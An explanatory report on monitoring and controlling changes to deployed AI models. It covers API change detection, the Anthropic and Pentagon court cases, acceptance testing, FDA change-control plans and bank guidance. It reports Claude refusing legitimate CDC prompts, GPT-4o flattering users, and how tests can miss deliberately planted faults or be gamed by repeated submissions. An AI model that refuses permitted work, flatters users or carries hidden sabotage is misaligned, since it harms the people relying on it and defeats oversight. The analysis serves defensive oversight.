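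A tester can monitor a closed model by comparing its current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this by sending the letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model gives for its first word. In controlled trials, this method could detect a single step of retraining. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal these probabilities.

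*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the words a model outputs. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them clearly more likely. If an unchanged model is equally likely to begin with either word, three requests will all give the same word with probability 1/4. The chance of this happening on five such prompts in a row is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Fifteen very short requests are therefore enough to raise a serious suspicion that the model has changed.

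*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests at each check and accumulates evidence across checks, which suits continuous monitoring. In the paper's trials, the system detected a new model, new serving software or compression of the weights at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers.

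| Method | Results on commercial services | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (2024) | 11 of 31 services differed from Meta's weights | $146 |
| Log probability tracking (2025) | 37 suspected changes among 189 services in over four months | $0.14 |
| Tied first words (2026) | 8 of 53 services changed in 23 days | $2.20 |
| Behavioural fingerprints (2026) | One host of the Kimi K2 model changed at nearly every check, while the service of the model's own developer never did | Not given |

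The log-probability study's results imply about 0.9 changes per service per year, and those of the study of tied words imply about 2.4. Both samples consisted largely of open models on hosting companies' servers, and the second favoured cheap services, so a customer of a major developer might see fewer changes. The log-probability study found one suspected change to Grok 4 and none to the 19 OpenAI services it monitored.

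### After the alarm

A marked test set costs more to run, so the insurer could compare samples every hour and run its archived claims only when an alarm goes off. *Log Probability Tracking* recommends this kind of combination.

Neither method can reveal who made a change or why. When the fingerprints of a service run by the hosting company Parasail changed in December 2025, Leshin and colleagues learned the cause from Parasail, which told them that one of its machines had failed and it had moved to another hardware supplier. When the researchers who tracked log probabilities asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. A replaced machine, a safety fix and a rogue employee's edit can all look alike from the outside. An insurer that wants to know the cause could negotiate a contract requiring the provider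 to explain a change within a few days of being asked.

The tests also cover only the inputs that someone chose to include. A general test set would probably have caught Grok's May edit, which affected answers on many subjects. It could easily have missed the February edit unless it included a question about who spreads misinformation. A test on tied first words might have detected the February edit, since the system prompt influences every answer, but it would not have shown which subject to look at.

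Where the tester sends the questions also matters. Someone testing Grok through the API in October 2025 would have missed the change on the website, and someone testing Claude through the API in March 2026 would have missed all the problems in Claude Code. The insurer's test claims need to go through the whole claims system, with its prompt, filters and tools, as real claims do.

Even well-chosen test questions can mislead if the model's settings differ from those in daily use. Kaplan retrained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour on his tests was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This was one small model that he had altered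 on purpose, so the effect may be weaker or absent in commercial models. But operators do shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in March 2026, and a deployer that has tested a model only with full reasoning would not know what worse behaviour such a cut might expose.

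## Claude at the Pentagon: what a vendor can change after delivery

When Claude and Grok began giving worse answers in 2025, users had to wait for Anthropic and xAI to fix the problem, because those companies ran the servers. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, instead used versions of Claude that Anthropic had delivered to it or to its contractors. In 2026 two federal courts considered whether Anthropic could still alter or disable Claude after delivery. One ruled for Anthropic and the other for the Department, though the judges disagreed more about what the law covers than about the technology.

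### A dispute over two restrictions

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, Anthropic's group of models for national security customers. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree to the Pentagon's demand. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, which barred it from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor.

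The two restrictions limited what the Department could do with Claude, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. The Department justified the designation mainly by its fear that Anthropic would interfere with the software itself.

### What the Department feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo dated 2 March that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed the company's red lines. He warned that the Department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

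Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports, which Anthropic submitted to the court, that the company had raised concerns about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

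Anthropic answered the memo with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The table compares Michael's concerns with the evidence before Judge Lin.

| Concern in the memo | Evidence before the court | The Department's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | Offered no evidence that it could |
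| Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it | Offered no evidence of changes to deployed models |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or back doors | The Department and cloud hosts test each new model before approving it | Made hidden flaws in new models its main technical argument |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | Anthropic's only restrictions were those in its usage policy | Cited a meeting about having to call Anthropic for exceptions |

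The last concern was about actions. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Department call the company in real time when it wanted an exception to a red line. This would have given Anthropic a contractual veto but no technical means of enforcing it, though a commander would still have good reason to dislike the arrangement.

Anthropic's account of its own powers is stronger evidence than such accounts usually are, because the Department ran the systems and had every reason to contradict it, but did not. Michael had said that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for intrusions, but the Department's lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access".

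Her finding covers one company and mainly one part of the system. The weights of a deployed Claude model stay the same, but in these systems a cloud host, a contractor or the Department itself runs the serving software around them. A compiler bug like the one that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 could change the model's answers without changing the weights the Department had approved. To learn who can change the running system, the Department would have to ask every company involved the same questions.

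Removing Anthropic's access also makes faults harder to find and fix. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic learned of its server faults in 2025 partly from customers' complaints, and it could repair those faults itself. If Claude Gov had a serious fault, the military's staff would have to notice it, and Anthropic could only advise them or train a replacement model.

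### "Any person" who may "manipulate"

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation in a different court under each.

| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Acts such as sabotage, and also "manipulate" a product |
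| Where Anthropic sued | The federal district court in northern California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

By the time the California case reached judgment, the Department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It argued instead that a future model might contain an unapproved change that testers would struggle to find. Judge Lin answered that the Department already tested each model on the scenarios in which it meant to use it, and had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. She added that the Department controlled when it would deploy any future model, so the danger was not urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic could respond.

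She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks rather than open disagreements over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The order is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. In it, the judges noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which has built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful. They told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them or updates to them. Most of Anthropic's evidence was about what happens after delivery.

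The majority decided the case largely on what happens before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act covers the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A vendor that cannot change a delivered model can still decide how its replacement will behave, and the military will eventually need that replacement.

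Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, the Act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic *did* meet the Act's definition of a risk. The summary very probably dropped a "not", since it contradicts her quoted words.

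The two rulings can stand together, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending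 in November.

### Control of the next version

Whether or not its legal reasoning stands, the majority was right that cutting off remote access gives a deployer control of only the running version, because the developer still decides what the next one will be like.

A vendor's choices can affect a customer even when the vendor doesn't interfere. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Safeguards that Anthropic had chosen for the general public led the model to refuse some of the CDC's prompts, even though the agency had legitimate reasons to ask. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

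The next version poses a more gradual risk than the one in Michael's memo, which was that a remote switch could stop Claude in the middle of a battle. The Department tests a new version and chooses when to install it, and if it rejects that version, the old one keeps working. The military could then be left with an ageing model while its rivals move on. A customer has months to respond to that, and the Department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude.

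The "trapped in amber" argument is strongest when the customer has no alternative supplier. The customer can use an acceptance test to reject a bad version, but not to make the vendor supply a good one. If Anthropic had been the only company able to build such a model, its choices about the next version would have given it power over the military, even without access to the current one. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. Buying from several suppliers protects a customer from this kind of power better than any technical control.

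The majority's argument also applies to every developer, since all of them shape their models through training and most customers will eventually want the newer version. If that is enough to count as manipulation, the law is little help in identifying risky vendors. The Department conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It considered Anthropic different because it could not trust the company.

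### How far acceptance tests close the gap

Acceptance tests are the obvious way to keep control of the next version without trusting its maker. Under the existing procedure, as Ramasamy described it, Anthropic supplies the model, and cloud providers and the Department run security tests and their own evaluations before anyone uses it in operations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines from other models and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluation, and only responds to feedback and requests.

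The protection this gives depends on the pass mark. Suppose testers run 500 independent cases and can recognise any failure. A good version would fail 1 case in 1,000, and a bad version 1 in 100.

| Rule for accepting a version | Chance that the good version passes | Chance that the bad version passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 500 cases | 61% | 0.7% |
| At most one failure | 91% | 4% |
| At most two failures | 99% | 12% |

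A rule of no failures would reject the good version about two times in five, even though it sounds the safest. Testing more cases improves both columns, which is the main reason to automate as much of the marking as possible.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. If a vendor submits ten equally bad versions under the middle rule, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The problem is worse if the testers reuse the cases and tell the vendor which ones the system failed, since the vendor can then fix only those answers. A deployer should therefore keep some cases secret, replace them regularly and treat a pass on the fifth attempt with more suspicion than a pass on the first.

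Tests of this kind are good at finding restrictions that a vendor has openly trained into a model. If a new version refused 5% of legitimate requests for military planning, a tester who made 100 such requests would have a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The Department's practical complaint is that Anthropic's limits might obstruct lawful work, and it could check for this with fairly little testing before installing anything.

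Deliberate, hidden sabotage is much harder to find. Suppose someone trained a model to give wrong answers about only one location, which a soldier would enter as an eight-figure grid reference. A 100-kilometre square contains 100 million such references, so a million test prompts, each using a different reference, would have a 1% chance of including the right one. Output tests cover only what testers think to ask, as OpenAI found with flattery, and a saboteur can choose a question they wouldn't think of. As with SolarWinds, a signature would confirm only that the model came from Anthropic.

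Government lawyers made a version of this argument in California. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware. They were right that nobody can inspect a model part by part. But that would also be true of any model that replaced Claude, so the argument supports stricter testing and tighter limits for all vendors more than it supports excluding one.

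The limits of testing would support excluding one vendor if that vendor were much more likely than the others to plant a fault. The remaining risk is roughly the chance that a vendor would plant a fault multiplied by the chance that the tests would miss it. If the tests miss half of all planted faults, the risk is 1 in 2,000 for a vendor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting one, and 1 in 100 for a vendor with a 1 in 50 chance. The weaker the tests, the more the deployer has to rely on its opinion of the vendor, so the Department was entitled to consider how much it trusted each one.

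It is unclear whether the Pentagon had grounds to distrust Anthropic. Before the dispute, it had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She noted that Hegseth had talked of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude as essential to national security, and that Michael wrote the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A company planning secret sabotage would also have had good reason to sign the contract and avoid attention.

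Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes the Department's side, as he had in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy elsewhere, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it is weaker evidence that the vendor would secretly tamper with the product.

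If a hidden fault passes the tests, requiring two models from different developers to agree before anyone acts on a recommendation can limit the damage. A saboteur would then have to compromise both. Using two models is expensive, and they may share innocent mistakes because they learned from similar text, but they are unlikely to share a deliberately planted fault.

### What a procurement contract can require

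A deployer can use an acceptance test to stop an update only if it has the right to refuse that update. Under the White House budget office's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), federal agencies buying AI should seek contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components, and should keep testing and monitoring what they have bought. They should also protect themselves against dependence on a single vendor, for instance through rights to move data and models elsewhere. The memo does not apply to national security systems, so it would not have governed the Department's most sensitive uses of Claude.

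Advance notice of an update gives an agency time to test it. To act on a bad result, the agency also needs to be able to keep the old version, or return to it if a fault appears later. For a promise of rollback to work, somebody has to keep the old weights together with the serving software, prompts and filters that worked with them, and the vendor has to agree to support them for a stated period. Even then, the old version may not be able to read stored records if the new one has changed their format.

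The insurer with the AI claims system could ask its supplier for 60 days' notice of a new version, a description of what has changed, and the ability to run both versions side by side during that time. It could also ask for the right to return to the old version for six months after switching, unless the old version has a security flaw too dangerous to leave in place. A small insurer may not get all of this from a large developer. Federal agencies have a better chance because they buy on a larger scale, and if a developer accepts these terms for them, other customers may find the terms easier to get.

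### When the vendor keeps the connection

Unlike the Pentagon, most customers use models hosted by the developer or a cloud company, and can lose access to them overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A business that depended on one of them would have had to manage without it for 19 days, even if it had tested the model carefully and had a good relationship with Anthropic.

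The military had feared that a vendor would use its control over a model against the government, but in June the government used a vendor's control over its models to cut off their supply. Anyone who can give the vendor orders can have a hosted system disabled, and anyone who breaks into the vendor's network may be able to disable it too. A deployer that considers only whether it trusts the vendor overlooks the risk from these other people.

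A vendor's remote access can also protect the public, as it did when OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier GPT-4o. If OpenAI had delivered copies it could no longer reach, it would have had to persuade each customer to switch back. Whether a deployer should want its vendor to have remote access therefore depends on whether an unexpected shutdown would be worse for it than a fault that nobody can fix quickly.

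A deployer can sometimes find out for itself what access a vendor has. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, and that this connection extended to the controls for the battery and power supply. Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

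The older bus was in roughly the same position as Claude Gov, because its manufacturer could not change it remotely. Ruter could cut off remote changes to the new bus by removing its SIM card, but it would then lose remote diagnostics and quick repairs. It also considered the less drastic option of delaying signals to the bus so that its own staff could examine each update before it arrived. The manufacturer would still supply updates, but Ruter would decide when to let them through. Ruter would still need people who could tell harmless updates from harmful ones, which is easier to do with a bus's software than with a language model's weights.

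## Medical devices: approving future changes in advance

A hospital that buys an AI system to read medical images rarely has staff who can judge updates to it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does part of this judging for all hospitals, because manufacturers need its authorisation before they can sell most AI devices that help diagnose disease.

The FDA has different arrangements for the use of a device and for changes to it. Clinicians oversee the use, since they see the output and can overrule it. Manufacturers and hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. For a significant change, the manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves certain changes in advance.

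Injury reports are a weak check on a gradual loss of quality. Suppose a clinic network uses an AI system to screen people with diabetes for eye damage, and 500 of the patients it screens each year have such damage. If an update cut the system's detection rate from 89% to 84%, the system would miss 25 more of these patients a year. Some might lose part of their sight years later, and few people would connect that with the update.

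### The three parts of a plan

Congress created predetermined change control plans in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application to market the device, and if the FDA agrees to it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes later without another application (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version from December 2024. It covers all three main routes to market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, De Novo review for new kinds of device, and 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale.

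The table illustrates the plan's three parts with a hypothetical retinal-screening model, which examines photographs of the back of the eye and refers patients who need a specialist.

| Part | What the manufacturer describes | The retinal model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, and how, when and on how many devices it will install them | Retraining on new photographs, at most twice a year, on all devices |
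| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | A fixed test set, with pass marks for the whole set and for each age group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others | Better results with new cameras, but a risk of worse results for older patients |

According to Baumhardt's account of the December 2024 version, the test data should come from several sites and be independent of the training data. The manufacturer should also say what will trigger retraining, and test each change both separately and in combination with the others. Even a protocol this detailed is limited by the quality of its measurements.

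The manufacturer also has to plan how it will tell users about each change and how it will update the device's identifier for each new version. The identifier helps with overseeing use too, because if an injury report includes the version, investigators can tell whether the problem began with an update.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three routes. Each device's public summary should describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance required. A reader can learn what a manufacturer may change, but not necessarily which changes it has made or what the test results were, because the manufacturer keeps those records in its own quality system. That makes it hard for outsiders to study whether updates under these plans have helped or harmed patients.

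### Which changes fall outside

According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a manufacturer can document and release a change under the plan if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the protocol describes. Otherwise, the manufacturer must assess the change under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices, which in most cases means a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without authorisation risks enforcement action, including seizure of the device.

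A retraining plan generally cannot cover changes to what the device is for. The retinal model's manufacturer could not use one to add the detection of glaucoma, another eye disease. The FDA may allow some changes to the indications for use, which describe the patients and conditions a device is meant for. It judges each plan against the benefits and risks of the particular device. A plan could well cover support for a new type of camera, since the FDA gives changes to inputs as an example of what a plan may contain, but the manufacturer would have to list that change in the plan.

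Under a plan, the FDA approves a procedure for updates. The manufacturer then carries out the procedure and judges the results itself, and the FDA does not examine each update before its release. Because the FDA relies on the manufacturer in this way, it may refuse to clear a plan if the company has failed to follow the rules on quality systems. This is a reasonable way to use a small number of expert reviewers, but it lets a company that wants to release an update decide whether the update passed.

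### Two updates to the retinal model

Suppose the plan allows retraining if sensitivity stays at or above 87% and specificity at or above 90% on a locked test set, which the manufacturer may not alter or train on. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model refers, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The plan also requires that no age group's sensitivity fall by more than 2 percentage points. The test set includes 1,000 patients with the disease.

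| | Authorised version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Specificity, all patients | 91.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity, under 50 (200 patients) | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, 50 to 69 (500 patients) | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Sensitivity, 70 and over (300 patients) | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| Result | In use | Passes | Fails |

Update B has the best overall scores and finds 21 more patients than the authorised version, but it fails because it misses 12 more of the oldest patients. Some doctors would accept that trade-off. Settling the question in advance helps because the manufacturer has to choose a rule before it knows which version the rule will block.

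If an update fails testing, the manufacturer may still release it after resolving the failure and retesting. If the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the FDA expects it to record an "unresolvable failure" and not release the update. Allowing a retest makes sense when, for example, somebody has mislabelled the test photographs. But it also gives the manufacturer several attempts, and with a subgroup of 300 patients, an update could pass one of them by chance.

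Suppose retraining changes the model's answer for 30 of the 300 oldest patients, and each change is equally likely to be for the better or the worse. The model is no worse for this group, but its measured sensitivity will still fall by more than 2 points about one time in ten. If each change instead has a 70% chance of being for the worse, the true fall is 4 points, but the update will still pass about 16% of the time. If a manufacturer tried three such versions, each on fresh patients, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would pass. With 3,000 patients in the group and the same proportions, each kind of error would happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

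The plan also has to specify what the 2 points are measured from. If each update is compared only with the one before, five updates could each lower sensitivity for the oldest patients by 1.5 points, taking it from 87% to 79.5%, while gains among younger patients kept the overall figure above 87%. Comparing every update with the authorised version prevents this. Congress took a similar precaution with competitors' devices. When a company seeks clearance because its device is similar to one with a plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan (Sidley, 2023).

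### When a better model misleads its users

An update can pass every test in the plan and still leave patients worse off, because doctors have learned to work with the old version. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients with the disease also have cataracts, which blur the photographs. Doctors have noticed that the model often misses the disease in these patients, so they personally check every cataract patient's photographs and catch all the cases it missed. Then the manufacturer releases an update.

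| Patients with the disease | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the model, with cataracts | 60 | 15 |
| Missed by the model, without cataracts | 40 | 55 |
| Missed by the model in total | 100 | 70 |
| Still missed after the doctors' check | 40 | 55 |

The model's sensitivity has risen from 90% to 93%. Among the 800 patients without cataracts it has fallen from 95% to about 93.1%, which is within the 2-point limit. But the doctors are still checking the patients the model now handles well, so the clinic as a whole misses 15 more people than before. If the doctors had known about the change, they could have spent some of that time on other patients.

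Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) analyse this kind of problem in *Update Opacity*. Hatherley had introduced the term the year before for cases in which expert users cannot say why a model now gives a different output for the same input. The two philosophers treat it as a failure to give people information they can use. Sometimes nobody has recorded the change, or the record is in a technical document that a doctor has no time to open. Even a doctor who reads it may not learn what to do differently, since a note that engineers have retrained a model on recent cases does not identify which patients to check.

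The main example is an imagined system that helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly. The developer retrains the model on recent cases, and its overall accuracy improves a little. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer. The update is well within what the regulator has allowed.

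Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update mistakenly keeps a patient under observation instead of transferring them, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor what had changed. Action oversight has failed because of an update, even though the update was sound.

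Doctors can have the same difficulty even on a day with no update. If two hospitals run different versions, a doctor who works at both may carry habits from one to the other. A staged rollout deliberately keeps different versions in use for a while, so the manufacturer needs to tell users which version they have.

### Disclosing only the larger changes

Telling users about every change would not solve the problem. A radiologist who used ten AI tools, each updated monthly, would receive 120 notices a year and might soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying users only when a change is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system.

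The developer first chooses the measures that matter for the system's use, such as accuracy, stability and results for particular groups, and sorts the possible scores into a few levels. A change that moves the system to a different level calls for a stronger response, such as reassessment or a return to the old version. If the system stays at the same level, the developer calculates how far its scores have moved since deployment and notifies users if the distance exceeds a set threshold. In symbols, it discloses the update when

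Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

where m₀ is the list of scores at deployment, mᵢ the list after update i, Δ the distance between them and ε the threshold. One simple distance is the sum of the absolute differences. For update A to the retinal model, the three age groups' sensitivities moved by 1, 2 and 1 points and specificity by 0.5, which makes 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the manufacturer would notify users, although the update passed.

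If the developer measured distance only from the originally deployed version, and the next update exactly reversed update A, the distance would be zero and the developer would not tell users about the change, although they had just adapted to the new behaviour. The developer should therefore also measure the distance from the last version it told users about.

The content of the notice matters as much as the threshold for sending it. In the cataract example, sensitivity might have risen by 3 points in every age group, a total of 9, which would trigger a notice. But doctors who read only that the model now finds more disease at every age would not know to change whom they check. They would need separate results for patients with and without cataracts, which the developer will report only if it knows how doctors have been using the system. Hospitals could tell developers which outputs their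 staff routinely double-check.

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that the threshold determines only when to disclose a change. They suggest a short banner inside the stroke system, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a summary one click away and a full record for auditors. Users or their organisations would acknowledge the notice, so that a later investigation could establish who knew about the change. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested whether such banners improve doctors' decisions, and clicking to acknowledge a notice doesn't prove that anyone read it. Still, a banner that names a group of patients gives doctors information they can act on. The FDA's requirement to plan for communication with users does not guarantee that they will get such information.

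### Banks: guidance for the user of the model

The FDA deals with the manufacturer, which makes each update and knows what changed, whereas US bank regulators supervise the bank, which may be using a model that someone else built.

The main guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice for statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay.

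A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, by checking that it performs as expected and identifying its limitations. How often the bank revalidates the model depends partly on how frequently and extensively the model changes. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. No regulator approves a list of future changes, and the bank decides how much checking each change needs.

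The bank may never see the code, data or method behind a vendor's model. The regulators still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, to validate it or have someone else do so, and to keep comparing its outputs with what actually happens. The regulators do not mention requiring vendors to announce changes. Comparing outputs with results can expose an unannounced bad update, but slowly, since a borrower who should have been refused may keep paying for a year before defaulting. *How AI is changing model risk management*, by the consultancy KPMG, recommends writing change controls into vendor contracts and argues that frequent retraining makes managing changes central.

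SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover the models that change fastest. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that these systems are still subject to the general expectations for banks' risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they may do so if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

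The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since partly filled the gap. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may adapt its checks to how fast a system changes and how much it depends on models that a third party continuously updates. These steps are optional, since the framework creates no new requirements for banks. A bank that wants to know about a vendor's unannounced updates still has to negotiate for notice or run its own tests.

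### Does approval freeze the system?

A common objection to requiring approval for every change is that the system stays the same while the conditions it works in change. Babic and colleagues raised this concern when they warned against "regulatory lockdown". The retinal model shows how quickly it can matter. Suppose the model detects 89% of cases in photographs from existing cameras but only 75% in those from a new type, and that every three months another 5% of patients are photographed with the new cameras. After nine months, overall sensitivity is 0.85 × 89% + 0.15 × 75%, or about 86.9%, which is below the standard an update would have to meet, even though the model hasn't changed.

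If the manufacturer needed a new submission to retrain the model, patients would keep getting worse results while it prepared the application and the FDA reviewed it. With a plan that lists retraining for new cameras, the manufacturer could release the improved version as soon as it finished the tests. This answers the objection better than leaving all changes to the manufacturer's judgement would. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned and documented at the initial assessment.

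But the locked test set can become outdated even if the model is updated. If all its photographs come from the old cameras, the original model will keep scoring 89% on it, however badly it does in the clinics. Suppose a retrained version detects 86.5% of cases with the old cameras and 88% with the new. It would fail the test because it scores below the required 87% on the old photographs, yet it would find more disease than the original once the new cameras took more than about 16% of the photographs. The manufacturer can avoid this by planning to add photographs from new cameras as a separate part of the test set and keeping the old part for comparison. It then has to decide in advance how much weight to give each part.

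These plans work only for changes that somebody foresaw. The manufacturer could write a broader plan, such as one that allowed any retraining that improved accuracy. But the FDA would then be approving little more than the accuracy test, and any harm the test didn't measure could get through. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have met a plan of that kind. This is a good reason for the FDA to insist on a limited number of specific changes, even though it makes the plans less flexible.

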